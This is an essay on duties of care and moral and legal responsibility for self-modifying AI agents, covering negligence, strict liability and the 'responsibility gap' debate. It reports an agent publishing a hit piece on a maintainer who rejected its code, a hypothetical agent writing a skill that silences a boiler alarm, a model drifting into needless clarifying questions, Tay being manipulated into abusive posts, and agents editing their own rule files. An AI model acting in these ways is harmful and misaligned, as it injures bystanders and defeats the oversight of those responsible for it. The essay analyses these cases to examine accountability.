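# Duties of care for designers and users of AI agents that change their own rules

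## Agents that change their own rules, and what a duty of care is

A learning agent is software or a robot that acts towards goals without step-by-step instruction and changes its behaviour with experience. Most are built around a large language model, a program that generates text, and have the means to act on that text, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account and a store of notes. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Courts have long imposed such duties on drivers, doctors and manufacturers, but the things those people handle mostly stay as their makers left them. A month after release, a learning agent can be running on rules that nobody at the company that made it wrote or has read, in a setting where nobody tested it. If it then injures someone, it may be unclear who should have prevented the injury and who should pay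 for it.

A frozen agent, whose governing rules do not change after release, is the easier case. It can still do unexpected things, because language models choose their words partly by chance and because old rules can give new results in new circumstances. But if it causes an accident, it was running on the same rules that the testers examined. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating released models, between release and retirement a model collects a benchmark report, a review by people who try to make it misbehave, integration tests and increasingly an outside body's approval. Each of these refers to the exact set of numbers that makes up the model. If those numbers change, the paperwork describes a model that is no longer running. The paper treats this loss of certification as the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of the cost of computing.

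### Where the rules can change

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into its underlying model, its context (prompts and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. Let $\Pi$ be the whole agent, $\tau$ the record of what it did on a task, and $r$ the feedback it received. Self-evolution is then a function $f$ with $f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$, where $\Pi'$ is the agent that takes on the next task. Any of the components can differ between $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$, but the difference has to persist and affect behaviour, so following an instruction once does not count. Keeping a log does not count either unless the agent later uses it, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Self-modification, in this sense, is a lasting change the agent makes to what governs its later behaviour. Where the agent makes the change strongly affects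 how long it lasts and whether a person can read it.

The hardest changes to inspect are those to the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a language model responds to an input. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training text. The model lists the implications of a new passage, and a standard training routine adjusts the weights to fit that list. The researchers had the model produce many such "self-edits", tested them, and reinforced the ones that led the updated model to answer questions better. Its accuracy on questions about a passage it could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training routine. An open model with 27 billion parameters was given its own weights and its graded answers. It diagnosed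 where it was failing and edited the weights directly, which made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen. In one family of models that Liu tried, the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves.

A change to the weights lasts until someone loads an earlier copy. SEAL's self-edits are ordinary sentences, so a person can read them and see what the update was meant to teach the model. But nobody can confidently tell from the weights how the update changed the rest of the model's behaviour. In practice, people have to run the model and observe what it does.

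Both systems are research projects. Composer, a coding model sold by the company Cursor, is a similar commercial system. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Cursor runs this loop, rather than Composer itself, and that matters for responsibility because it makes the changes the company's own acts, however much they depend on what the model did the day before.

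Memory is easier to inspect because it consists of words. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories from details that the system derives from past chats. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, even if the user has deleted the chat it came from. Derived details change as the system updates what seems useful. Thurrott reported that a version that began rolling out in June 2026 curates memories in the background, whereas the older one relied on users to keep them current. Most of what the system stores is harmless, such as the fact that someone is training for a marathon, but a remembered preference not to be asked before a purchase would work as a rule. Users can read a summary of what the system remembers, though OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

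Some agents can also edit their own standing instructions. OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own machine, loads several plain-text files at the start of every session. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, one of these holds operating rules and another, SOUL.md, holds persona, tone and boundaries. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with "This file is yours to evolve" and includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change. This request offers limited protection, because it is in the same file that the agent may edit. An edit lasts until the agent or a person changes it again. The owner can read the files in full, and can recover earlier versions if they have saved them.

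Finally, an agent can write tools and code. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, creates new "skills" as it works. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with supporting files, that stays on disk until the agent or a person removes it. People can read skills like any other document. Nous Research warns in its documentation that if a user points Hermes at a shared folder without making it read-only, the agent can alter the skills there too, so one person's agent may change how a colleague's agent behaves.

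Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further and let an agent rewrite its whole program, including the part that does the rewriting. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring those that perform well, has it produce a modified version of itself, tests that version and adds it to the archive. Over many rounds the agents developed persistent memory and ways of tracking their own performance, and these improvements carried over to other kinds of task. The researchers ran everything in a sandbox and kept the tests out of the agents' reach, along with the choice of parents in the main experiments. The resulting Python code is readable by a programmer, though there are many generations of it to read. The underlying language model stayed frozen throughout, so a company can truthfully report that its model has not changed since release when the agent a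 customer is running may have changed a great deal.

### Novel environments

An environment is novel if it differs, in ways that can affect the agent's behaviour, from the settings in which the designers trained and tested the agent. A new office with the same software and kind of work is hardly novel. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists what a model may encounter only after release, including very long streams of input, users whose requirements shift, a changing mix of tasks, and forms of feedback absent in training.

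In coding, for example, Composer is trained mainly in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues say that these imitate the computer much better than they imitate the person using it. Suppose an agent passes every test in a simulation like that, where the tests check whether its code runs. Its owner then sets it to work on a public software project, where a human reviewer can reject code that runs. The test scores don't show how the agent will behave after a rejection, because no test included one, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't show it either.

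Learning makes this worse, since the new setting can also change the agent. When Cursor trained Composer on live use, the reward penalised bad edits but did not penalise the model for failing to edit, so the model drifted towards asking clarifying questions whenever an edit was risky. Unchecked, this would have steeply reduced the rate of editing. The engineers noticed the drift through monitoring and changed the reward. The drift was only a nuisance, but it shows that a test result can go out of date even when the test is still good. How often self-modification becomes dangerous is a question for experiments.

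### The parties

A case much like the refused contribution occurred in February 2026. An agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and a post of about 1,100 words attacking him appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The main account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is the injured party's version, since Shambaugh wrote it, but it includes evidence against the explanation he prefers.

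The case includes all the parties. The model developers are the companies that trained the language models. There were several because the operator switched between providers so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. The agent builder is whoever wrote OpenClaw. "Designer" covers both model developers and agent builders. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its task, access and limits. Here that was the operator, who gave the agent its own machine and accounts and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The user directs the agent from day to day. That was also the operator, whose direction consisted of messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh was the bystander, someone harmed who had not built, deployed or used the agent.

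In private use, the deployer and the user are often the same person. In a hospital they would usually be different, with the hospital as deployer and a nurse as user. A single company can be both model developer and agent builder, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The operator of MJ Rathbun may also have done some of the builder's work. The agent's SOUL.md contained lines that are not in OpenClaw's template, including "Don't stand down", and it is unclear who added them. The operator did not know when that line was added. Shambaugh guesses that the operator wrote some of the file and the agent added to it. The Shamblog gives odds of 75% that the agent attacked without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI. Outsiders cannot check the operator's story because the only available logs are of the agent's public activity.

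### Blame, duty and liability

Asking whose fault the post was runs together questions that have different answers.

Moral blame is about what a person has done. The case for blaming the operator is that they could have foreseen trouble from an unsupervised agent with combative instructions, could have supervised it, and left it running for six days after the attack. Blame usually requires some knowledge and some control, so when a learning machine does harm, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias calls this the "responsibility gap".

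A duty of care applies before anything has gone wrong. It is a reason to read the agent's posts before they go out or to restrict where it can publish, and a person can breach it even if no harm results.

Legal liability means having to compensate an injured person under the law of a particular place. People can be liable without being to blame, as when a careful employer has to pay for a collision that its van driver caused at work. Someone who texts at the wheel and hits nobody has behaved badly but owes no damages. The law also sometimes recognises no duty where most people would see a moral one. English and American courts, for instance, generally do not require a passer-by to pull a stranger out of a pond.

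At least for now, legal responsibility has to be divided among people and companies, not assigned to the agent itself. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), an article on copyright, patents and tort (the law of civil wrongs), assumes that current AI systems lack the consciousness and culpability on which legal accountability rests.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the claimant generally has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and loses if any one of them is missing. (Most civil-law countries reach comparable results through general provisions on fault in their codes.)

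Suppose a landlord uses a learning agent to run the heating in a block of flats. After the boiler's pressure alarm goes off falsely a dozen times, the agent writes itself a skill that silences the alarm. One night the pressure rises dangerously high, no alarm sounds, and the boiler bursts and scalds a tenant.

*Duty* asks whether the defendant owed this claimant any care at all. The landlord plainly owed it to the tenant. The agent builder had no contract with the tenant, but since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932 that has not been a complete answer in English or Scottish law. May Donoghue had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought, from a bottle said to contain a decomposed snail, and the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to the eventual consumer. (The Lords ruled on the law alone. Nobody ever proved the snail.)

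*Breach* means falling below the standard of care, which is the amount of precaution a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. The tenant might argue that the builder should never have shipped an agent that could silence a safety alarm, and that the landlord should have looked at the skills the agent had written, which were in plain text.

*Causation* means that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness. If the boiler would have burst before anyone could answer the alarm, the claim fails, however careless everyone was. Courts also refuse claims where the link between the carelessness and the harm is too remote. In judging this, they consider foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of this kind. *Damage* is a loss that the law recognises, such as burns. An injury to reputation such as Shambaugh's would usually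 fall under defamation, which has its own rules.

Self-modification causes the most difficulty in proving breach and causation. The tenant has to show what rules the agent was following on the night of the accident, but the agent may have rewritten them by the time lawyers ask. A dated skill file or a saved version history could quickly show what the rules were, but if the agent's weights were altered and no earlier copy exists, the tenant might never be able to prove it. The tenant also has to find someone to sue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that a person with a claim over a digital product must identify the responsible legal entity, prove the action and find a court that accepts the case. If the operator is anonymous, the claim fails at the first of these steps.

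Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not they took reasonable care, so there is no need to prove breach. Mukherjee and Chang cite an old example from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law: the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it is abnormally dangerous. Many countries apply a form of strict liability to manufacturers of defective products, although what makes a self-modifying product defective is disputed. Extending strict liability to AI agents would spare a tenant from having to show what a reasonable builder or landlord would have done about a skill that neither of them wrote, but it would also make careful designers pay alongside careless ones. Ordinary strict liability still requires proof of causation, which Mukherjee and Chang think the law cannot handle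 here because human and machine contributions become too entangled to separate. They therefore propose strict or no-fault schemes that cover whole enterprises and sectors and replace the inquiry into causation, which is a much larger change than dropping the need to prove carelessness.

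## The argument that nobody can be blamed

No-fault schemes are more attractive if many accidents involving learning machines are nobody's fault. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that such accidents would become more and more common. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but his argument is fundamentally about whether it is fair to blame anyone for what a machine did after it had changed its own rules.

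The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Nobody controls a machine in this sense unless they can predict what it will do.
3. If a machine changes its own rules in operation, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
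4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought society would use such machines anyway. He thought tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis in remote areas were too complicated for programs with fixed rules, and that a human supervisor would often be too slow or too expensive.

He links control to prediction through his account of operating manuals. A manual lists how a device will respond to what its operator does. As long as the device behaves as listed, the operator can steer it, and accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If it behaves differently, it has a flaw, and responsibility returns to the maker. The manual can be unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame goes to whoever made it. The manual passes control from maker to operator, but no manual can list responses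 that a learning machine has yet to acquire. The maker of such a machine therefore no longer has full control and cannot pass it to the operator.

Matthias traces the same loss through the history of programming. The programmer began as a coder, who wrote every line and could find and fix any error. In programs built from logical rules, programmers lost track of the order in which the computer would apply the rules, but they could still read them. They can no longer read what a neural network has learned. With reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in live use, what the program has learned also keeps changing, and the designer has to permit errors because the machine learns by making them. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the code. The programmer has become a "creator of 'software organisms'" and has handed part of the control to the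 machine's surroundings.

*Hyperagents*, in which an agent rewrote its own program over many generations, is close to the end of that list. But the claim that a creator is less responsible than a coder needs a separate argument. *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (2021) concludes that when software designs a product, sometimes by simulated evolution, the software's users and its developers are both responsible for flaws in the product. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf take a similar view of designers whose agents rewrite themselves.

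### The elevator and the robot dog

Some office towers already had adaptive elevators in 2004. The controller learns where people tend to wait and adjusts to them, so if a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, idle cars start to wait there. Matthias imagines such an elevator leaving an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and a lot of money is lost. The maker may be able to prove that the program will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but it cannot predict what the elevator will do on a particular afternoon, because the building's traffic will have changed the settings by then. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible for the delay.

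His other case is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that can adjust its own gait. It learns that galloping saves battery power by reducing friction with the floor, and while galloping around the flat it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the maker is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody. He leaves the question open, though his argument suggests that nobody is.

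Both cases are easier than they look, because people can often control a machine by limiting it, even when they cannot predict what it will do. The elevator's goal is to reduce overall waiting, and a program can do that while leaving someone on a quiet floor for a very long time, if this shortens the wait for many others. An engineer who chooses that goal can foresee this without knowing which passenger will be unlucky. A rule giving priority to any call more than five minutes old would have prevented most very long waits, whatever the elevator had learned. Similarly, a company that lets a robot search for efficient gaits should expect some of them to be fast, and homes often have children in them. The company could have capped the robot's speed without imagining that it would gallop.

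### How much a person has to know

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, rejects the premise that responsibility requires control. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer at that moment, but knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive. On this account, the driver is responsible, and so is the owner of a self-driving car that hits someone. The owner cannot know when or where an accident will happen, but the possible kinds of accident are limited and familiar.

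This does not quite refute Matthias, since the driver did have control when getting into the car. But it shows that the control can come before the accident. This still damages his argument, because a maker has plenty of control before release.

Matthias anticipated part of this, admitting in a footnote that people can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically. But he argues that knowing, for example, that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, and so does not help decide who is responsible.

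Blame does not require certainty. Knowing the statistical risk can be enough, depending on how large the risk is and what the maker did about it. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, and they cannot know beforehand whether they will, but people still blame them for taking the risk. If a maker knows that one robot dog in a thousand will injure a child, and a cheap bumper would prevent most of those injuries, selling the dog without the bumper is blameworthy even though nobody knows which child will be hurt. If the risk is tiny, the maker has reduced it as far as it reasonably can, and buyers know about it, there may be nobody to blame.

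A failure rate, like any other test result, may no longer hold once an agent has rewritten its instructions in an untested setting. Matthias's argument is therefore more convincing about makers who lack reliable statistics than about makers who merely lack certainty. But having no idea how a machine will behave is itself a reason for caution, and a company that knowingly releases such a machine widely is risking other people's safety.

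Learning machines also differ in how opaque they are. Matthias himself says that people can inspect and correct rules written in symbols, and the same is true of skills that an agent keeps in plain English. A landlord who could have opened a file and found an instruction to silence the boiler alarm has a much weaker claim of ignorance than the maker of Matthias's elevator.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

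Philosophers call the approach used on the epileptic driver "tracing". If someone had no control when the harm occurred, one looks for an earlier choice they did control and asks whether it was wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use the example of a drunk driver. He may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame for getting into the car drunk, and so indirectly for the crash. The person to blame can also be someone other than the one who acted, as when a saboteur damages another person's car. Similarly, the engineers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine into use in that state can be to blame for its accident.

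Matthias comes close to accepting this. In another footnote he says that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without properly describing its dangers in the manual. He calls this "a different point", and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But if a warning would have led parents to keep the robot dog away from their child, its absence is a good reason to blame the maker for the injury. The only remaining gap is that nobody is *directly* to blame for the gallop.

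Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where a machine has done something for which blame is fitting, although no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it, which contradicts the condition that no human can be blamed.

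This objection defeats their definition more clearly than it defeats Matthias's argument, whose four steps conclude only that nobody is responsible for a harm, which is not a contradiction. Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which they quote, also avoids the problem. On his account, there is a gap when nobody is responsible for what a machine did but a human who had done the same thing would have been. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody thinks there is a gap in responsibility when a young child breaks something. That seems right, though people usually ask who was looking after the child.

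Tracing fails if the person could not have foreseen this kind of harm when they made the earlier choice, and the Cambridge chapter accepts that there may be a real gap in such cases. (The legal test of foreseeability is separate.) Tracing also fails if the earlier choice was reasonable. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes is not to blame, and neither is a robot maker that tested thoroughly, capped the speed and warned the parents.

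Another difficulty is that the earlier choices may belong to many people. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes an automated car with a human driver, a manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from other drivers, and public agencies that set standards and license drivers. Each may have done something slightly unwise that would have been harmless alone. This "problem of many hands" is older than AI and also occurs in companies and bureaucracies.

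### Machines with ends of their own

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a reason to think that tracing would fail completely for sufficiently advanced machines. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction or a mistaken order. For Sparrow, an agent is autonomous to the extent that its actions come from its own ends, and to that extent nobody else can be responsible for them. He therefore thinks that neither the programmer nor the commanding officer can be responsible, and that the aircraft can't be punished. He objects to blaming the officer anyway, because this would sometimes mean holding officers entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot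 Responsibility Gap*). He thinks that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

The Cambridge chapter answers with the case of an officer who gives a gun to a child soldier. The child has its own ends and the officer cannot control what it does in battle, but if it shoots civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. If that is right, a person who arms a machine could be responsible for what it does even if the machine has its own ends. Sparrow is also writing about a much stronger kind of autonomy than that of weapons that merely choose a path to a target, which he says raise no new ethical questions. Today's learning agents mostly pursue tasks people have given them, so they probably do not have ends of their own in his sense.

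Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, sides with Sparrow. He argues that once a truly autonomous robot is out in the world, its actions have no causal connection to its makers, and even a morally perfect company would have no say in them. He thinks it would be better not to release such robots, or to make people accept responsibility for them in advance, as he and Ryan Tonkens have proposed. His claim about causation is hard to accept, since the robot would not be out in the world if the company had not released it. He also limits the claim to autonomy resembling free will and says that nobody has built such a robot yet, so his argument does not rule out tracing for the agents that exist.

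### Whether the remaining gap matters

Peter Königs, whom Champagne quotes at length, accepts that there can be harms for which nobody is to blame, even indirectly. He sees little reason to worry, because this happens only where nobody was careless or malicious. Careless makers remain blameworthy, so they still have a reason to take care. Much of the dispute over this view is about how to use the term "responsibility gap". Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, but Königs had already said that, on such a definition, he would deny that there are any gaps. Daniel Tigard does deny that there are any. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, he thinks that once the concepts are clear there is nothing to bridge.

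A more substantial disagreement concerns accidents that happen despite reasonable precautions. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as summarised by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept AI accidents on similar terms if the risk is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers broadly know what reasonable care involves when building a bridge, but people still disagree about what it involves for AI. Until they agree on a standard, a company's claim that its agent did harm despite reasonable care is very hard to assess.

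Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think Matthias found only one of at least four responsibility gaps. He found the *culpability gap*, where nobody deserves blame for a harm. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* arises when a government body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example they give is a manager who sincerely believes that reducing her product's bad effects is not her job.

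Tracing only helps with culpability. It may show that the landlord should have read the agent's files, but it does not explain to the injured tenant why the agent wrote that rule. Matthias's argument could also widen the active responsibility gap, since designers who believe that nobody can be blamed for what a learning machine does have less reason to be careful with one. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that a person who sets up a machine to do wrong in order to escape blame is to blame for setting it up.

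They prefer the term *control gaps*, which they also use in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). A machine has a control gap if its actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate, so that it exposes people to unacceptable risk. Its makers and regulators have a duty to close the gap. They can make the machine better at responding to moral considerations, give a human operator the understanding and the means to intervene, build in safety barriers, or restrict where the machine may operate. If a robot dog can run into toddlers at speed, it already has a control gap when it leaves the factory, and its maker has failed in this duty even if no child is ever hurt.

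This seems a more useful way to think about designers, because they can use it to decide what to do before an accident. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) moves in the same direction and proposes to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon (2024), however, trace much of the debate to an old philosophical disagreement about how much resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes matter to responsibility. If they are right, better engineering will not settle the debate.

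### Blaming the agent

The remaining candidate for blame is the agent itself. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), argued that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. It has to interact with its surroundings, change its state unprompted, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. Its actions must also be able to cause moral good or evil. A learning agent could meet these conditions. But Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility. An agent could be accountable for a wrong as its source, and people could modify or delete it for that reason, without the agent deserving blame. Their view therefore does little to close Matthias's responsibility gap.

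Most philosophers deny that robots can be morally responsible. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) calls this view "almost a foregone conclusion" but goes on to question it. A common argument for the view is that robots lack a necessary capacity, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer from punishment. This argument is vulnerable because engineers can reply that the next generation of robots will have the missing capacity.

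In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this reply by granting robots every capacity that anyone might require for responsibility. They argue that robots would still not be responsible, because of how they acquired those capacities. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one, until their dean secretly has her brainwashed into having Ann's values. Beth now works like Ann and, on reflection, approves of doing so. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in all relevant respects, because Beth's values came from manipulation and she cannot give them up. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position, since engineers gave it the values it acts on.

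Learning does not make the robot blameworthy, in their view. A robot needs a goal before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning this goal is the reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour. The programmers choose it, it guides everything the robot learns afterwards, and the robot seems unable to get rid of it. This seriously challenges the idea that an agent could become blameworthy by modifying itself. Even an agent that can rewrite its statement of values, as OpenClaw's can, revises it according to dispositions that came from training. But an agent that could also edit its own weights might be able to shed those dispositions.

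An obvious objection is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that responsibility depends on the kind of influence, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. Zacharus Gudmunsen disputed this in 2025, comparing designed machines to the "design cases" in the literature on free will. In the best known of these, also by Mele, a goddess creates a human embryo so that the man it becomes will perform a particular act thirty years later. Some philosophers say he is responsible for the act, as much as anyone else whose character has causes they did not choose. Others look for a feature that sets him apart from ordinary people, such as the goddess having planned the act. Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories put much tighter constraints on how designers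 would have to make them.

If he is right, it is possible in principle to build an agent that deserves blame. That does not mean anyone has built one, and the law could make an agent a legal person, as it does with companies, whether or not the agent deserved blame. A blameworthy agent would also not excuse the people who built or released it. Someone who trains a violent bodyguard and sends him into a crowd is to blame, along with the bodyguard, for the injuries he causes, and a designer who carelessly released a blameworthy agent would be in a similar position.

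## Why the designer stays responsible when the agent rewrites itself

Floridi and Sanders set out what a machine would need to count as a moral agent. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) thought computer scientists still had to answer whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. In *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, they argued that it could not. Their claim is about moral responsibility, so it does not settle who would have to pay damages.

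### Three kinds of rule table

They picture an agent as a table of rules. At any moment the agent is in some state, which includes everything it has stored, and it receives some input. The table gives the next state, and part of that state is visible from outside, as words on a screen or the movement of an arm. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input and $T$ is the table, then

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, x_t).$$

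If the agent can rewrite its rules, each step may also produce a new table:

$$(s_{t+1}, T_{t+1}) = T_t(s_t, x_t).$$

A user sees only the visible part of the agent's state, while a designer can also read its table. Grodzinsky and her colleagues call these two views "levels of abstraction". The distinction matters because an agent with a fixed table can look from outside as if it is changing its rules. Suppose a heating controller's only rule is to warm the flat an hour before the tenant's average arrival time over the past week. When she changes jobs, the heating adjusts within days, and she may well think the controller has worked out a new rule. Its designer can see that the rule is the same as on the day of sale and that only the stored times have changed.

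Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, however clever it seems to the user, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. An agent with a fully modifiable table can replace any rule, including those meant to restrain it. Grodzinsky and colleagues suppose that such an agent also meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency, and conclude that its designer still has "strong moral responsibility". The designer's responsibility can hardly be weaker when the table is only partly modifiable, since the designer also chose which rules would stay fixed.

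The paper adds asterisks to "learning\*" and "intentionality\*" when the words refer to machines, to avoid suggesting that a machine learns or intends as a person does. *Why We Should Be Careful When Developing AA* (2020), a student's summary of the paper, lists three kinds of learning\*: learning facts, learning new processes and discovering new processes. A heating agent might record that one flat is empty on weekdays, receive a procedure for restarting the pump, and discover on its own that silencing an alarm stops the complaints. The asterisk is useful because people often blame an adult for a bad habit he has picked up, and without it they could easily move from "the agent learned to do this" to "the agent is to blame".

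A weakness of the model is that the line between the table and the state depends partly on how the agent is described. Take an agent that runs on a frozen language model and can edit its own instruction file. If the language model is the table, the table is unmodifiable and the file is part of the state. If the table is whatever determines what the agent does next, the file belongs to the table and the agent is rewriting its rules. On the first description, the designer would be fully responsible for anything the agent wrote in the file. By the same reasoning, a chipmaker, whose circuits never change, would be fully responsible for every program that runs on them. So whether the table is modifiable cannot by itself determine how much responsibility a designer has. But the model does show why self-modification doesn't cut the designer off from the result, because the first change an agent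 makes to its rules follows from rules the designer gave it.

### Ignorance as a lapse

Matthias reasoned that nobody is responsible for a machine that nobody can predict. Grodzinsky and colleagues start from the same difficulty but conclude that designers of unpredictable agents must take more care. They reject ignorance of an agent's later behaviour as a defence, because the ignorance, "willful or unintentional, is itself an ethical lapse". Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) quote this passage in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* and apply it to a real case. Buyers, the people who train neural networks and anyone who deploys an agent share the lapse with the designer.

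Their reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. A designer who releases a learning agent knows that it may come to behave in ways that nobody has predicted.
2. Some of this behaviour could harm people who never agreed to the risk.
3. Anyone who knowingly exposes others to such a risk must either find out enough about it first or limit what the agent can do.
4. So a designer who says "I had no idea it would do that" is admitting to a failure.

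*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) supports the first step. It accepts that people may be unable to predict what a learning agent will do in a particular situation, but says they will still understand in general how it works and will have to judge whether it is reliable and safe enough for its task. If they release agents that nobody can fairly answer for, it will be because they chose to, not because the technology was complex.

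Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011), in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, went further and argued that designers should mostly avoid self-modification. Some developers wanted agents to adapt as people do, but the paper's view was that the gains were too small to justify the "enormous risks". It considered the risks especially serious where the developer poorly understands the process and the people relying on the agent cannot easily notice it. "We prefer that [artificial agents] be boringly predictable," they wrote, and they said that in almost all situations the duty to protect the public should restrict self-modifying code and the use of neural networks.

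Part of their case concerns trust. People usually change slowly, but software can rewrite itself several times during one conversation, so a user may trust an agent because of good experiences with a program that no longer exists. They also doubted that anyone could test such software properly, because a designer can test the rules an agent starts with but not every set it might later adopt. Safeguards that the agent cannot alter would help, though they warned that later changes might defeat even these.

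### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to pick up people's habits of speech by talking to them on Twitter. In less than 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". It had built filters, run stress tests and studied Tay with varied groups of users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter a week later while testing it, and it posted about drugs.

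Miller and colleagues thought releasing Tay was reckless. They argued that software that learns from the public always has this kind of vulnerability, so Microsoft should have expected Tay to surprise it, even if nobody there could have guessed how. They concluded that developers of such software carry "an additional burden of care". With ordinary software, the code is fixed at release and somebody understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause, so a company can release a product, collect complaints and send out a repair. With a neural network that is still learning, there may be nobody who can find the cause of an error or correct it quickly.

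Miller and colleagues' most practical criticism is that Microsoft's staff did not check each of Tay's messages before it went out. If they had, the public would have seen none of the offensive ones, and the attackers, not knowing whether they were succeeding, would probably have decided that Tay was immune. Miller and colleagues regard human monitoring, at least for the first 24 hours, as the minimum that professional standards require.

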